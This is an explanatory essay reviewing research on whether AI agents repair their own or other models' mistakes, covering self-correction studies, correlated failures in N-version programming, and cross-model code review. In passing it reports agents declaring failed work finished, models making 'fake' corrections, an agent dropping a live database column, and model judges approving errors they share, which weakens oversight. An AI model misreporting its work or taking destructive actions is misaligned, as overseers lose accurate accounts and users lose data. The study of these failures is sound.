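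In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on planted errors could teach models to correct their own. They trained small models on correct solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems, studied the mistakes these models made, and wrote a program to generate similar ones. They then trained a second copy of each model on solutions with planted mistakes, each followed by a statement that it was wrong and a correction. One of these copies recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors, but only 8% of the errors made naturally by the model trained only on correct solutions.

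The planted errors were similar in kind to the natural ones. In multiplication, the program could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, but not their tendency to occur where the model's own calculation leads to them. Noticing an error wasn't always enough to fix it. One model recognised 78% of the natural multiplication errors but fixed only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it wrote the same wrong step again.

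These were toy tasks and very small models, but newer, larger models show the same pattern in a milder form. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review hardware design code without running it. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Another AI model had written most of the real bugs, so a bug that one model found plausible can be harder to spot even for a model that didn't write it. Both miss rates are low, and current models are clearly much better at this than the small ones above. But the 12 models also rejected about a fifth of the correct versions of these designs, so they may have caught some bugs because they were generally suspicious of the code rather than because they understood it.

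The gap is wider for database queries, which are closer to the shop's problem. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a scoring system that holds back doubtful answers. For the kinds of error that a model had to judge, the system held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself. It also held back at least a third of the unaltered correct answers. A repairing agent will probably do worse on faults that an agent caused than on faults planted to test it.

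### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and they often go back and revise part of it. Developers typically train them by rewarding correct final answers. On Tsui's benchmark, these models' blind spot was small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected errors in its own turn more often than errors in the user's.

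However, once a reasoning model has reached its own answer, it rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the rechecks after the first answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Rechecking took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in two open models. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers after checking, all by changing the formatting, while QwQ corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

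These findings are compatible with Tsui's because Tsui planted the errors, whereas here the errors were the models' own. A reasoning model can also catch its easier mistakes while working, so those left in its answer are likely to be the ones it finds hard to see. Kang and colleagues found that training on examples with more rechecking made models more accurate, but almost entirely by improving the first answer. The first answer gained 3.75 points on average, and later correction only 0.3. On this evidence, reasoning training should reduce incidents, but it may not much improve an agent's ability to repair those that still happen.

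A model can also stick to a mistake because it has already written its conclusion. Mahmud normally asked for a verdict first and the reasons afterwards. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion, but didn't change the verdict. Asking for the reasons first raised accuracy by 8 points on average for three models that usually give short answers. Telling them to trace the logic step by step while still giving the verdict first didn't help. Asking again didn't help either. When three models reviewed each design five times, all five verdicts were the same for 93% to 94% of the designs.

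Self-correction might get harder as models improve. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which rechecking seldom fixes. DeepSeek's chat model, the strongest of the three models tested, fixed 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that further progress could make this pattern worse. But DeepSeek's model fixed five errors out of 30, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and all three models are old.

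Li's results are more useful for showing that detecting, locating and fixing an error are separate skills. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its wrong solutions but fixed only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% and fixed 29.1%, presumably by solving some problems afresh without recognising that its first attempt had failed. Both models became worse at fixing an error when given their own guess at its location. This doesn't contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location, because a confident but wrong diagnosis can be worse than none.

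### What outside feedback adds

Models correct their own mistakes much better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models revise their work on several kinds of task. One was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard, but a model can easily check its answer by putting the values back into the formula. Revision removed about 66% of the errors on this task and made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. On general reasoning and expert questions, that second figure reached 13.25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, fixed 10.6% of its answers to the expert questions but made 9.3% wrong, so revision barely improved its score.

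A test or an error message can make other work checkable in the same way. It reveals a mistake without relying on the reasoning that caused it, and it can show when to stop revising. For an agent that has written a faulty program, a failing test serves the same purpose as the answer key that Huang and colleagues removed, as long as the test covers what the program is supposed to do.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models the error messages from failing tests but left them to explain the fault and repair the program. They compared this with generating the same total number of programs from scratch. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and repaired each one ten times, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh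 attempts. Generating more initial programs was more useful than repeatedly repairing a bad one.

In the same study, replacing GPT-4's explanations of the fault with a human programmer's raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 and the programmer worked from the same test results, so the extra successes came from better diagnosis. Current models would surely do better than GPT-4, but they would still be unable to undo some mistakes on their own. An agent that has dropped a column from a live database can't discard the result and try again, as a programmer can with a bad program, unless somebody kept a copy of the undamaged database.

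A model can also respond to feedback without correcting anything. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts into reasoning models' working to signal that they had made an early error. During the first solution, 67.1% of the responses were true corrections and 32.4% were what the paper calls "fake" corrections.

The feedback must also distinguish a good repair from a bad one. The empty folder that Google's agent found couldn't do that, and neither could a test that the shop's warehouse software reruns. The courier's delivery records could distinguish them, even if the agent still treated the two columns as the same.

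## Do different models fail on the same tasks?

A second model can catch a mistake that the first one can't detect, but only if the two tend to fail on different tasks. Engineers relied on this idea long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. A simpler form uses two programs and treats any disagreement as an alarm. Airbus controlled the slats and flaps of its A310 this way, and Swedish railways turned signals red whenever two programs gave different results.

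Much of the case for N-version programming rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, which would make joint failures very rare.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether different programs for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million.

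Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Copying probably doesn't explain the shared failures, because the programs that failed together came from both universities and the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The most experienced programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

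Knight and Leveson also suggested that so many of the remaining faults were shared because compilers and tests tend to catch one-off slips, so the faults that survive may be misunderstandings that many people have. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, an AI agent that tests its work as it goes will remove many of its slips, so the mistakes that reach a repairing agent may be the ones that another model is most likely to make too.

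The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to others, though the theory behind it is general.

### Why separate attempts fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by people who have no contact with each other can still fail on the same tasks, just because some tasks are harder than others.

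We can give each task its own failure probability, t. For Eckhardt and Lee, t was the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. For an AI model, t can be the proportion of separate attempts at a task that would fail. A single model can have such a rate because its output varies from one attempt to the next. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a finished program, by contrast, will keep failing on any input it has failed on once, until somebody fixes it.

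On any one task, two separate attempts both fail with probability t × t. Averaging over all the tasks gives the overall chance of a joint failure:

P(both fail) = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The second equality follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the rate at which two independent attempts would both fail, and the variance measures how much t differs from task to task. A variance can't be negative, so two attempts of the same kind fail together at least as often as independent ones would. The two rates are equal only if every task is equally hard.

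Suppose that Model A fails on 2% of its attempts at 90% of tasks, and on 52% of its attempts at the other 10%. Its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.52 = 0.07

and the chance that two attempts at the same task both fail is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.52² = 0.0274

Dividing 0.0274 by 0.07 gives 0.39, so if Model A is both the acting agent and the repairing agent, it fails to repair 39% of its own failures. That is much higher than its 7% failure rate across all tasks because about three-quarters of the tasks it fails on are hard for it, compared with only a tenth of all tasks.

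Each additional repair attempt helps less. If the first repair fails, the task is almost certainly hard, and a second repair by Model A fails 51% of the time. Both repairs fail on 20% of the original failures. If failures were independent, that figure would be about 0.5%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to systems built by different methods. Each kind of system now has its own failure probability on each task, and the formula becomes:

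P(A and B both fail) = mean of (t for A × t for B) = (mean for A × mean for B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to do badly on the same tasks. It is negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly, and then the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Model B and Model C are two possible repairing agents for Model A's failures. Model B also does worse on the hard tasks than on the rest, but the gap is smaller than Model A's. Model C does best on the tasks where Model A does worst.

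| Repairing agent | Failure rate on the 90% | Failure rate on the 10% | Overall failure rate | Share of Model A's failures it fails to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 20% |
| Model C | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.07 | 4% |

One repair by Model B is worth as much as two by Model A. All three models have the same overall failure rate, so benchmark scores alone would give an operator no reason to prefer one over another. The operator would need to know how each model does on the tasks that Model A gets wrong.

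The numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The repairing agent makes a fresh attempt and knows nothing about the first one. A handover breaks this assumption.
- Repairing the damage is exactly as hard as doing the original task. In practice it may be easier, because an alarm has revealed that something is wrong, or harder, because the data has gone.
- Something outside the two agents correctly determines whether each attempt failed, and a failed repair does no further damage.
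- The mix of tasks stays the same.

The rates also depend on more than the models. Out-of-date documentation, for example, raises t for every model that trusts it.

Making systems more reliable doesn't make their failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average once in 5,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

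### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs of the 349 models gave the same wrong answer to 42.3% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 12.7% by chance.

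Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the chance that two systems fail on the same task. Kim and colleagues instead took questions that both models had failed and measured how often they failed in the same way. Both measures matter for repair. If two agents disagree about why the shop's warehouse can't ship, the operator knows that at least one of them is wrong. But if both conclude that `ship_to` was a copy of `address`, their agreement looks like confirmation even if they are wrong.

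Random guessing is a rather weak baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Two people with nothing in common would probably agree more than a third of the time, so some of the agreement comes from the questions and would remain however different the models were.

Models from the same company agreed more, but accuracy mattered as well. On HELM, sharing a company raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy was worth about 5 points, while a shared company added 6.6 and a shared basic design 7.6. This is awkward for an operator, who wants a repairing agent that is both accurate and different. (Part of the accuracy effect could come from mistakes in the answer keys.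 If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will seem to share an error, and such questions make up more of an accurate model's apparent mistakes.)

More recent results suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it. An outside test of each answer could have identified it, and a repairing agent sometimes has such a test.

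Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, takes that into account:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

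If two such models answer four-option questions independently, they will both be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they agree on 88%, their similarity is 6.7 ÷ 18.7, or about 0.36. A score of zero means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a slight preference from a confident one.

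Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but after correcting for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

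Kim and colleagues found the same bias with a different method and explained how it arises. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with its own, so it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. A repairing agent that checks a fix against its own understanding has the same weakness, so it can approve mistakes by its own company's models even if it has no preference for those models.

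Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, which is consistent with the accuracy effect on the leaderboards. All of these models are now old. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from work on cloud systems, and tests on computer programs are closer to it.

### Programs written by AI

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and examined which further tests the remaining programs failed. In about 66% of pairs, failures overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the share was 72%.

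To measure what this costs, they grouped the programs and let each group vote. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. The figures depended heavily on where the programs came from:

| Programs in each group of three | Share of the independent gain achieved |
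|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, which directly supports bringing in a different model to make repairs. Changing the prompt did very little, even though one of the three prompt styles called for unconventional solutions. Telling the same agent to "try a different approach" probably won't help much.

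The choice of second model matters too. For the least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups of three achieved 59% of the independent gain. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone, compared with 0.97 for the most reliable pair. Replacing a weak model with a strong one can therefore help more than adding a second model.

Programs that fail in different ways can also share a cause. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which involved tracing connected areas of a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the grid's layout. Counting failed tests would have made these programs look more diverse than they were.

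In this experiment, stronger models failed less like other models, which seems to contradict the leaderboard studies. This is probably because the weaker models shared simple faults that the stronger ones avoided. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs, and four models had written 209 of them. The leaderboard figures instead describe which wrong option models choose once they have failed. So it is unclear whether better models will make better partners for one another, and the answer may depend on the kind of task. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, partly because of cost.

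*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the anti-missile program. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

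Most of the joint failures came from the same geometry mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems where both had failed at least once, more than half failed exactly the same tests.

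Changing the system could still have helped, depending on which one was chosen. Eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex passed the entry tests, and none of them failed afterwards. If another agent had written the faulty circle calculation, Codex would have been a good choice to repair it, but several other systems would have been poor choices. Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, so Codex may have been partly lucky.

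### Redundancy without independence

A second attempt can still help. Littlewood and colleagues concluded in their review that using different versions improves reliability, and that the disagreement is about how much. Ron and colleagues agree. They had every possible group of three from their 48 programs vote, and the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups.

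That average combines two kinds of failure that voting affected differently. One program had failed 10,469 times, mostly on tests that the others passed, and voting removed almost all of those failures because the other two programs outvoted it. Voting did not correct the shared mistake when two of the three programs had made it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which programs in each of the three languages failed together, so these are very probably the same tests.

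Voting can even raise the failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee showed that it helps on average if no task has a failure probability above one half. When a task's failure probability is higher than that, most of the voters are likely to be wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Model A in the worked example fails slightly more than half the time on its hard tasks. A vote among three of its attempts lowers the overall failure rate from 7% to 5.4%, compared with 1.4% if the failures were independent. Beyond five voters the rate starts to rise again, and with a very large number it approaches 10%, because the vote then goes wrong on nearly every hard task.

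Repair has an advantage over voting when a reliable test can recognise success, because it needs only one good attempt, while a vote needs a majority to be right. With such a test, Model A's failures would fall from 7% of all tasks to 2.7% if Model A attempted the repair, and to 1.4% if Model B did. Both are large improvements, though the figure would be 0.5% if the original attempt and the repair failed independently. Without a reliable test, the operator has to trust an agent's own verdict that the repair worked, and the results on judges suggest that this verdict is least trustworthy when the two agents are similar.

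### When the second model sees the first one's answer

So far the models have attempted the tasks separately. In practice, the repairing agent often receives a summary or log containing the acting agent's conclusions, which can influence it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how twelve models respond to a suggested answer, using more than ten million trials. In their main test, they had each model solve an arithmetic problem many times without help and noted its most common wrong answer. They then gave it the problem again with a suggested answer that appeared to come from a user or a tool such as a calculator. The suggestion was either the model's own most common wrong answer or a different one that was about as far from the correct answer and as easy to rule out by its last digit.

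Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, accepted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the other wrong answers 6.4% of the time. All nine models in this test accepted their own typical mistakes more often, though the size of the gap varied. Two large Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time and the other wrong answers about 65% of the time. One small Qwen model accepted nearly everything, so its gap could only be small.

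Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with an equation for the odds of the suggested answer against the correct one:

log-odds after the suggestion = w × log-odds before it + push from the suggestion

An ideally rational model would have w = 1, meaning that it would give its initial probabilities full weight when it added new evidence. The nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they gave their initial probabilities too little weight. But w was still above zero, so a suggestion had an advantage if the model already rated it as likely. In most of the problems examined, the model rated its typical mistake as more likely than the correct answer before it saw any suggestion. The suggestion then pushed it further towards that mistake.

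This makes a handover between similar models especially risky, because the repairing agent is likely to find the acting agent's mistake plausible too. In the shop's case, a repairing model that also tended to treat the two kinds of address as the same would have little reason to question a summary that called `ship_to` redundant, whereas a model that would have seen the difference might question it.

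Wrong suggestions hurt most where the model would have done well alone. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, a suggestion that was close but wrong raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because it put them in the right area. At two higher levels of ability, similar suggestions cut the share from 76.3% to 22.4% and from 100% to 40.8%. A bad summary may therefore hurt a capable repairing agent more than a weak agent.

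Checking a suggestion first didn't reliably stop the models from using a wrong one. Kawada and Kellis had models judge proposed solutions to logic puzzles separately, and the models often correctly rejected them. When the solutions they rejected appeared as suggestions, the models used them 93% to 100% of the time. A repairing agent could recognise a bad diagnosis when asked about it directly and still act on it during the repair.

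These tests used open-weight models and problems with short answers, whereas a repairing agent can query the database and discover that a diagnosis is wrong. The size of the effect in real repairs is unknown, but it could matter even if it were smaller than in arithmetic. In the worked example, Model B fails on 20% of Model A's failures when it starts afresh. If it saw Model A's wrong answer and adopted it in half of the cases it would otherwise have got right, it would fail on 60%, which is worse than the 39% for Model A working without a handover.

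## Does a fresh session or a different model repair better?

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, includes a review agent called Rubber Duck, which uses a model from a different company than the model doing the work. GitHub says it does this because a model reviewing its own work has "the same blind spots". At first, Rubber Duck only used GPT models to review Claude's work, but since May 2026 it has also used Claude to review GPT's (GitHub, 2026). A cheaper option is to open a new session of the same model.

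Most experiments that compare these options are about code review. One model writes a program, and another checks or rewrites it before anyone depends on it. That is close to repair, except that no data has been lost and the reviewer usually doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

### Two models in every pairing

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex) 116 recent programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but had no memory of the draft being written, so even a model reviewing its own work started fresh. It had to submit a final program without running any code, and hidden tests determined whether the program worked.

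Claude solved 106 of the problems alone and Codex solved 83, which left 10 failures by Claude and 33 by Codex for the reviewers to fix.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working drafts broken | Problems solved, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 83, then 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 83, then 98 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 106, then 96 |
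| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 106, then 106 |

Claude fixed 26 of Codex's 33 failures (79%), although it solved 91% of all the problems when working alone. At that 91% rate, it would have fixed about 30.

Shared difficulty could explain the whole shortfall. If Claude's ten failures were spread evenly over the 116 problems, about three would be among the 33 that Codex failed. But a hard contest problem tends to be hard for both models, so seven is plausible. In that case, Claude would have solved exactly 26 of the 33 without seeing a draft.

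The drafts may also have misled Claude, since a wrong suggestion can pull a model away from an answer it would have reached alone. The totals can't separate the two explanations. Claude alone would have solved at least 23 of the 33 problems and possibly all of them, so starting from the drafts could have led to anywhere from three more fixes to seven fewer. Over all 116 problems, Claude ended with 104 correct programs when it started from Codex's drafts, 83 of which already worked, and 106 when it started from scratch.

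More surprisingly, Codex fixed 64% of its own failures, not far below the 72% of problems it solved at the first attempt. If most of those failures had come from blind spots, Codex should have fixed far fewer on a second look, so many were probably slips. Codex spent an average of 39 seconds on each problem and Claude 86, so Codex may have checked less as it went. At least one failure had nothing to do with programming. The draft contained formatting marks that the test software couldn't read, and Claude repaired it by removing them. Claude's failures were harder for either reviewer to fix, though with only ten cases the true repair rate could be anywhere between 7% and 65%.

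When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 working programs and fixed three broken ones, a net loss that just passes the usual test for statistical significance. In one case it threw out a working method for calculating a running median and wrote a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that Codex tended to start over where Claude made small corrections, but they read only a selection of cases and did not count rewrites. The study's instructions to the reviewer may have encouraged rewriting, because it had to submit a program even when it had nothing to add.

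Even so, Codex finished with 96 correct programs when it started from Claude's drafts, compared with 83 alone, so it must have kept many solutions that it had failed to find itself. Starting from Codex's weaker drafts did not help Claude, the stronger reviewer.

For repair, the share of failures fixed matters more than the overall score, because an alarm has already shown that something is broken. The fix rates may even be underestimates, since these reviewers did not know which drafts had failed and could not test their changes.

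### A new session of the same model

Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) made the original case for a fresh session. It relied partly on Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily in a user's message than in their own reply. A new session presents the old work as somebody else's, so the model should review it more critically.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reanalysed that data and added reviews by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Ten kinds of reviewer each examined every piece three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

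Song scored each review by its F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if a reviewer finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms, so it can't score well by objecting to everything. Claude's F1 averaged 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the work, a 1.5-point difference that could easily be due to chance. The new session found slightly fewer of the errors, 27.1% against 28.3%, but raised fewer false alarms.

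The results differed across the three rounds of reviews. In the first, the new session led by 37.2% to 25.7%, and the March paper had based its significance test on that round alone. In the second, the original session led by 28.6% to 25.0%. Song dropped the third round for the original session after an audit found that 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, which made it impossible to confirm that they were unedited model output. The excluded round had a low score, so including it would have favored the new session.

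The 360 reviews by Claude survive only as transcriptions, without the model's raw output, and Song calls the remaining ones unverified. Fourteen reviews by other models failed, and Song excluded those as well. The comparison also changed both the session and the access to the user's request, which only the original session could see.

A more basic reason not to conclude that old sessions are harmless is that separate sessions had planted the errors, so the original session contained none of the reasoning that led to them. A new session should help most when the old one contains a false belief, as in the Gemini CLI incident.

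Asking again in the same conversation was worse than starting a new one. When Song had Claude review the work again for anything it had missed, F1 fell to 21.7%. This was the only one of the nine alternatives that differed significantly from a new session.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether a fresh session helps after an agent has made a mistake naturally. Their agents worked through chains of 20 requests in real open-source projects, with hidden tests checking each request. Sometimes an agent reported a request as finished when its work had failed the tests. For three models, they compared continuing the same conversation with starting a new one on the same faulty code. They didn't mention the fault in either case. The new conversation didn't help. Claude Fable 5 failed the next request about four percentage points more often after the restart,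 and the other two models showed no clear change.

Telling the models about the failure made much more difference. When a message in the original conversation said only that the work had failed verification, five models repaired 29% to 45% of these failures in one attempt. The message also helped in new conversations, where ten models got 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests to pass by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. The two sets of figures measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which kind of session repairs better.

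False alarms, however, were more dangerous in new sessions. Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told agents that correct work had failed. Agents continuing the same session went on to break that work less than 2% of the time. In new sessions, agents broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases when one in ten correct pieces of work drew a false alarm. A new session discards the acting agent's true beliefs along with its false ones, so the repairing agent has to work out again why the code is the way it is, and it may remove something that was there for a reason.

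### A second opinion from another company

Song's other result is better evidence for using two models. With the same instructions, one new Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one GPT-5.4 session found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference is statistically significant, and across all combinations of rounds, the mixed pair's worst result (44.7%) was above the best result for two Claude sessions.

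But GPT-5.4 might have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing one of two GPT-5.4 reviews with a Claude review thus added about four percentage points, compared with 14 for replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review. If the gains came from mixing models, they should have been closer in size.

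Some evidence suggests that the models noticed different things. Of the errors that at least one of two Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. This overlap was 46% for a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session, and 37% for Claude and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing only the session did not lower the overlap, which was 60% between the original and new Claude sessions. Low overlap is not always useful, because it can also come from a reviewer that finds very few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24.0%, lower than Claude's in either kind of session.

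The automatic scoring adds more doubt. Song's program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing their words with a Korean answer key. In the first round, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 new-session reviews in English, so it may have found more errors than it got credit for. The program could also count a finding as correct just because it pointed to the right line.

A different model also has its own knowledge gaps. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps, and most of these were objections that a tool or feature did not exist when the writing model had used it correctly. A repairing agent with the same gap could remove a working part of a system because it did not recognize the tool or feature.

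It is also unclear whether the second model should see what the first one found. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) had a review system re-review eight programs with planted defects, three times each. The system identified the defect in 18 of 24 runs when it saw the other model family's findings and in 22 of 24 when it did not. With only eight programs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Evidence from everyday use is no clearer, because public records rarely show which model wrote or reviewed the code (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

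### Different, or just stronger?

The experiments by Xiang and colleagues and by Song used models that are no longer current. Cuadron and Gupta ran the closest test with newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 109 wrong programs from each of ten models and paired each program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all the programs without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run their own tests.

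Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer, but it accepted 77% of the wrong programs. It accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 19% of pairs. The other Claude models and the Chinese models accepted even more wrong programs, while three OpenAI models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct programs.

The OpenAI models give only limited support for using a different reviewer. They caught more wrong programs when reviewing other models' work than their own, but nearly all the extra catches came from being more suspicious in general, and very few from being better at recognising a fault. Each model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong programs and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. But the models also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct programs, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. Reviewing another model's work therefore raised the rejection rate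 by 30 to 36 points for wrong programs and by 27 to 31 points for correct ones.

The reviewers did not know who wrote the code, so something in the code must have made them suspicious. They were probably comparing it with their own answer, a habit Kim and colleagues described in judges. That habit would also make correct work look wrong when another model had interpreted the request differently.

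The pattern was much weaker elsewhere. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong programs and 75% of other models', but four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference. Research on whether models favour their own writing is similarly mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down.

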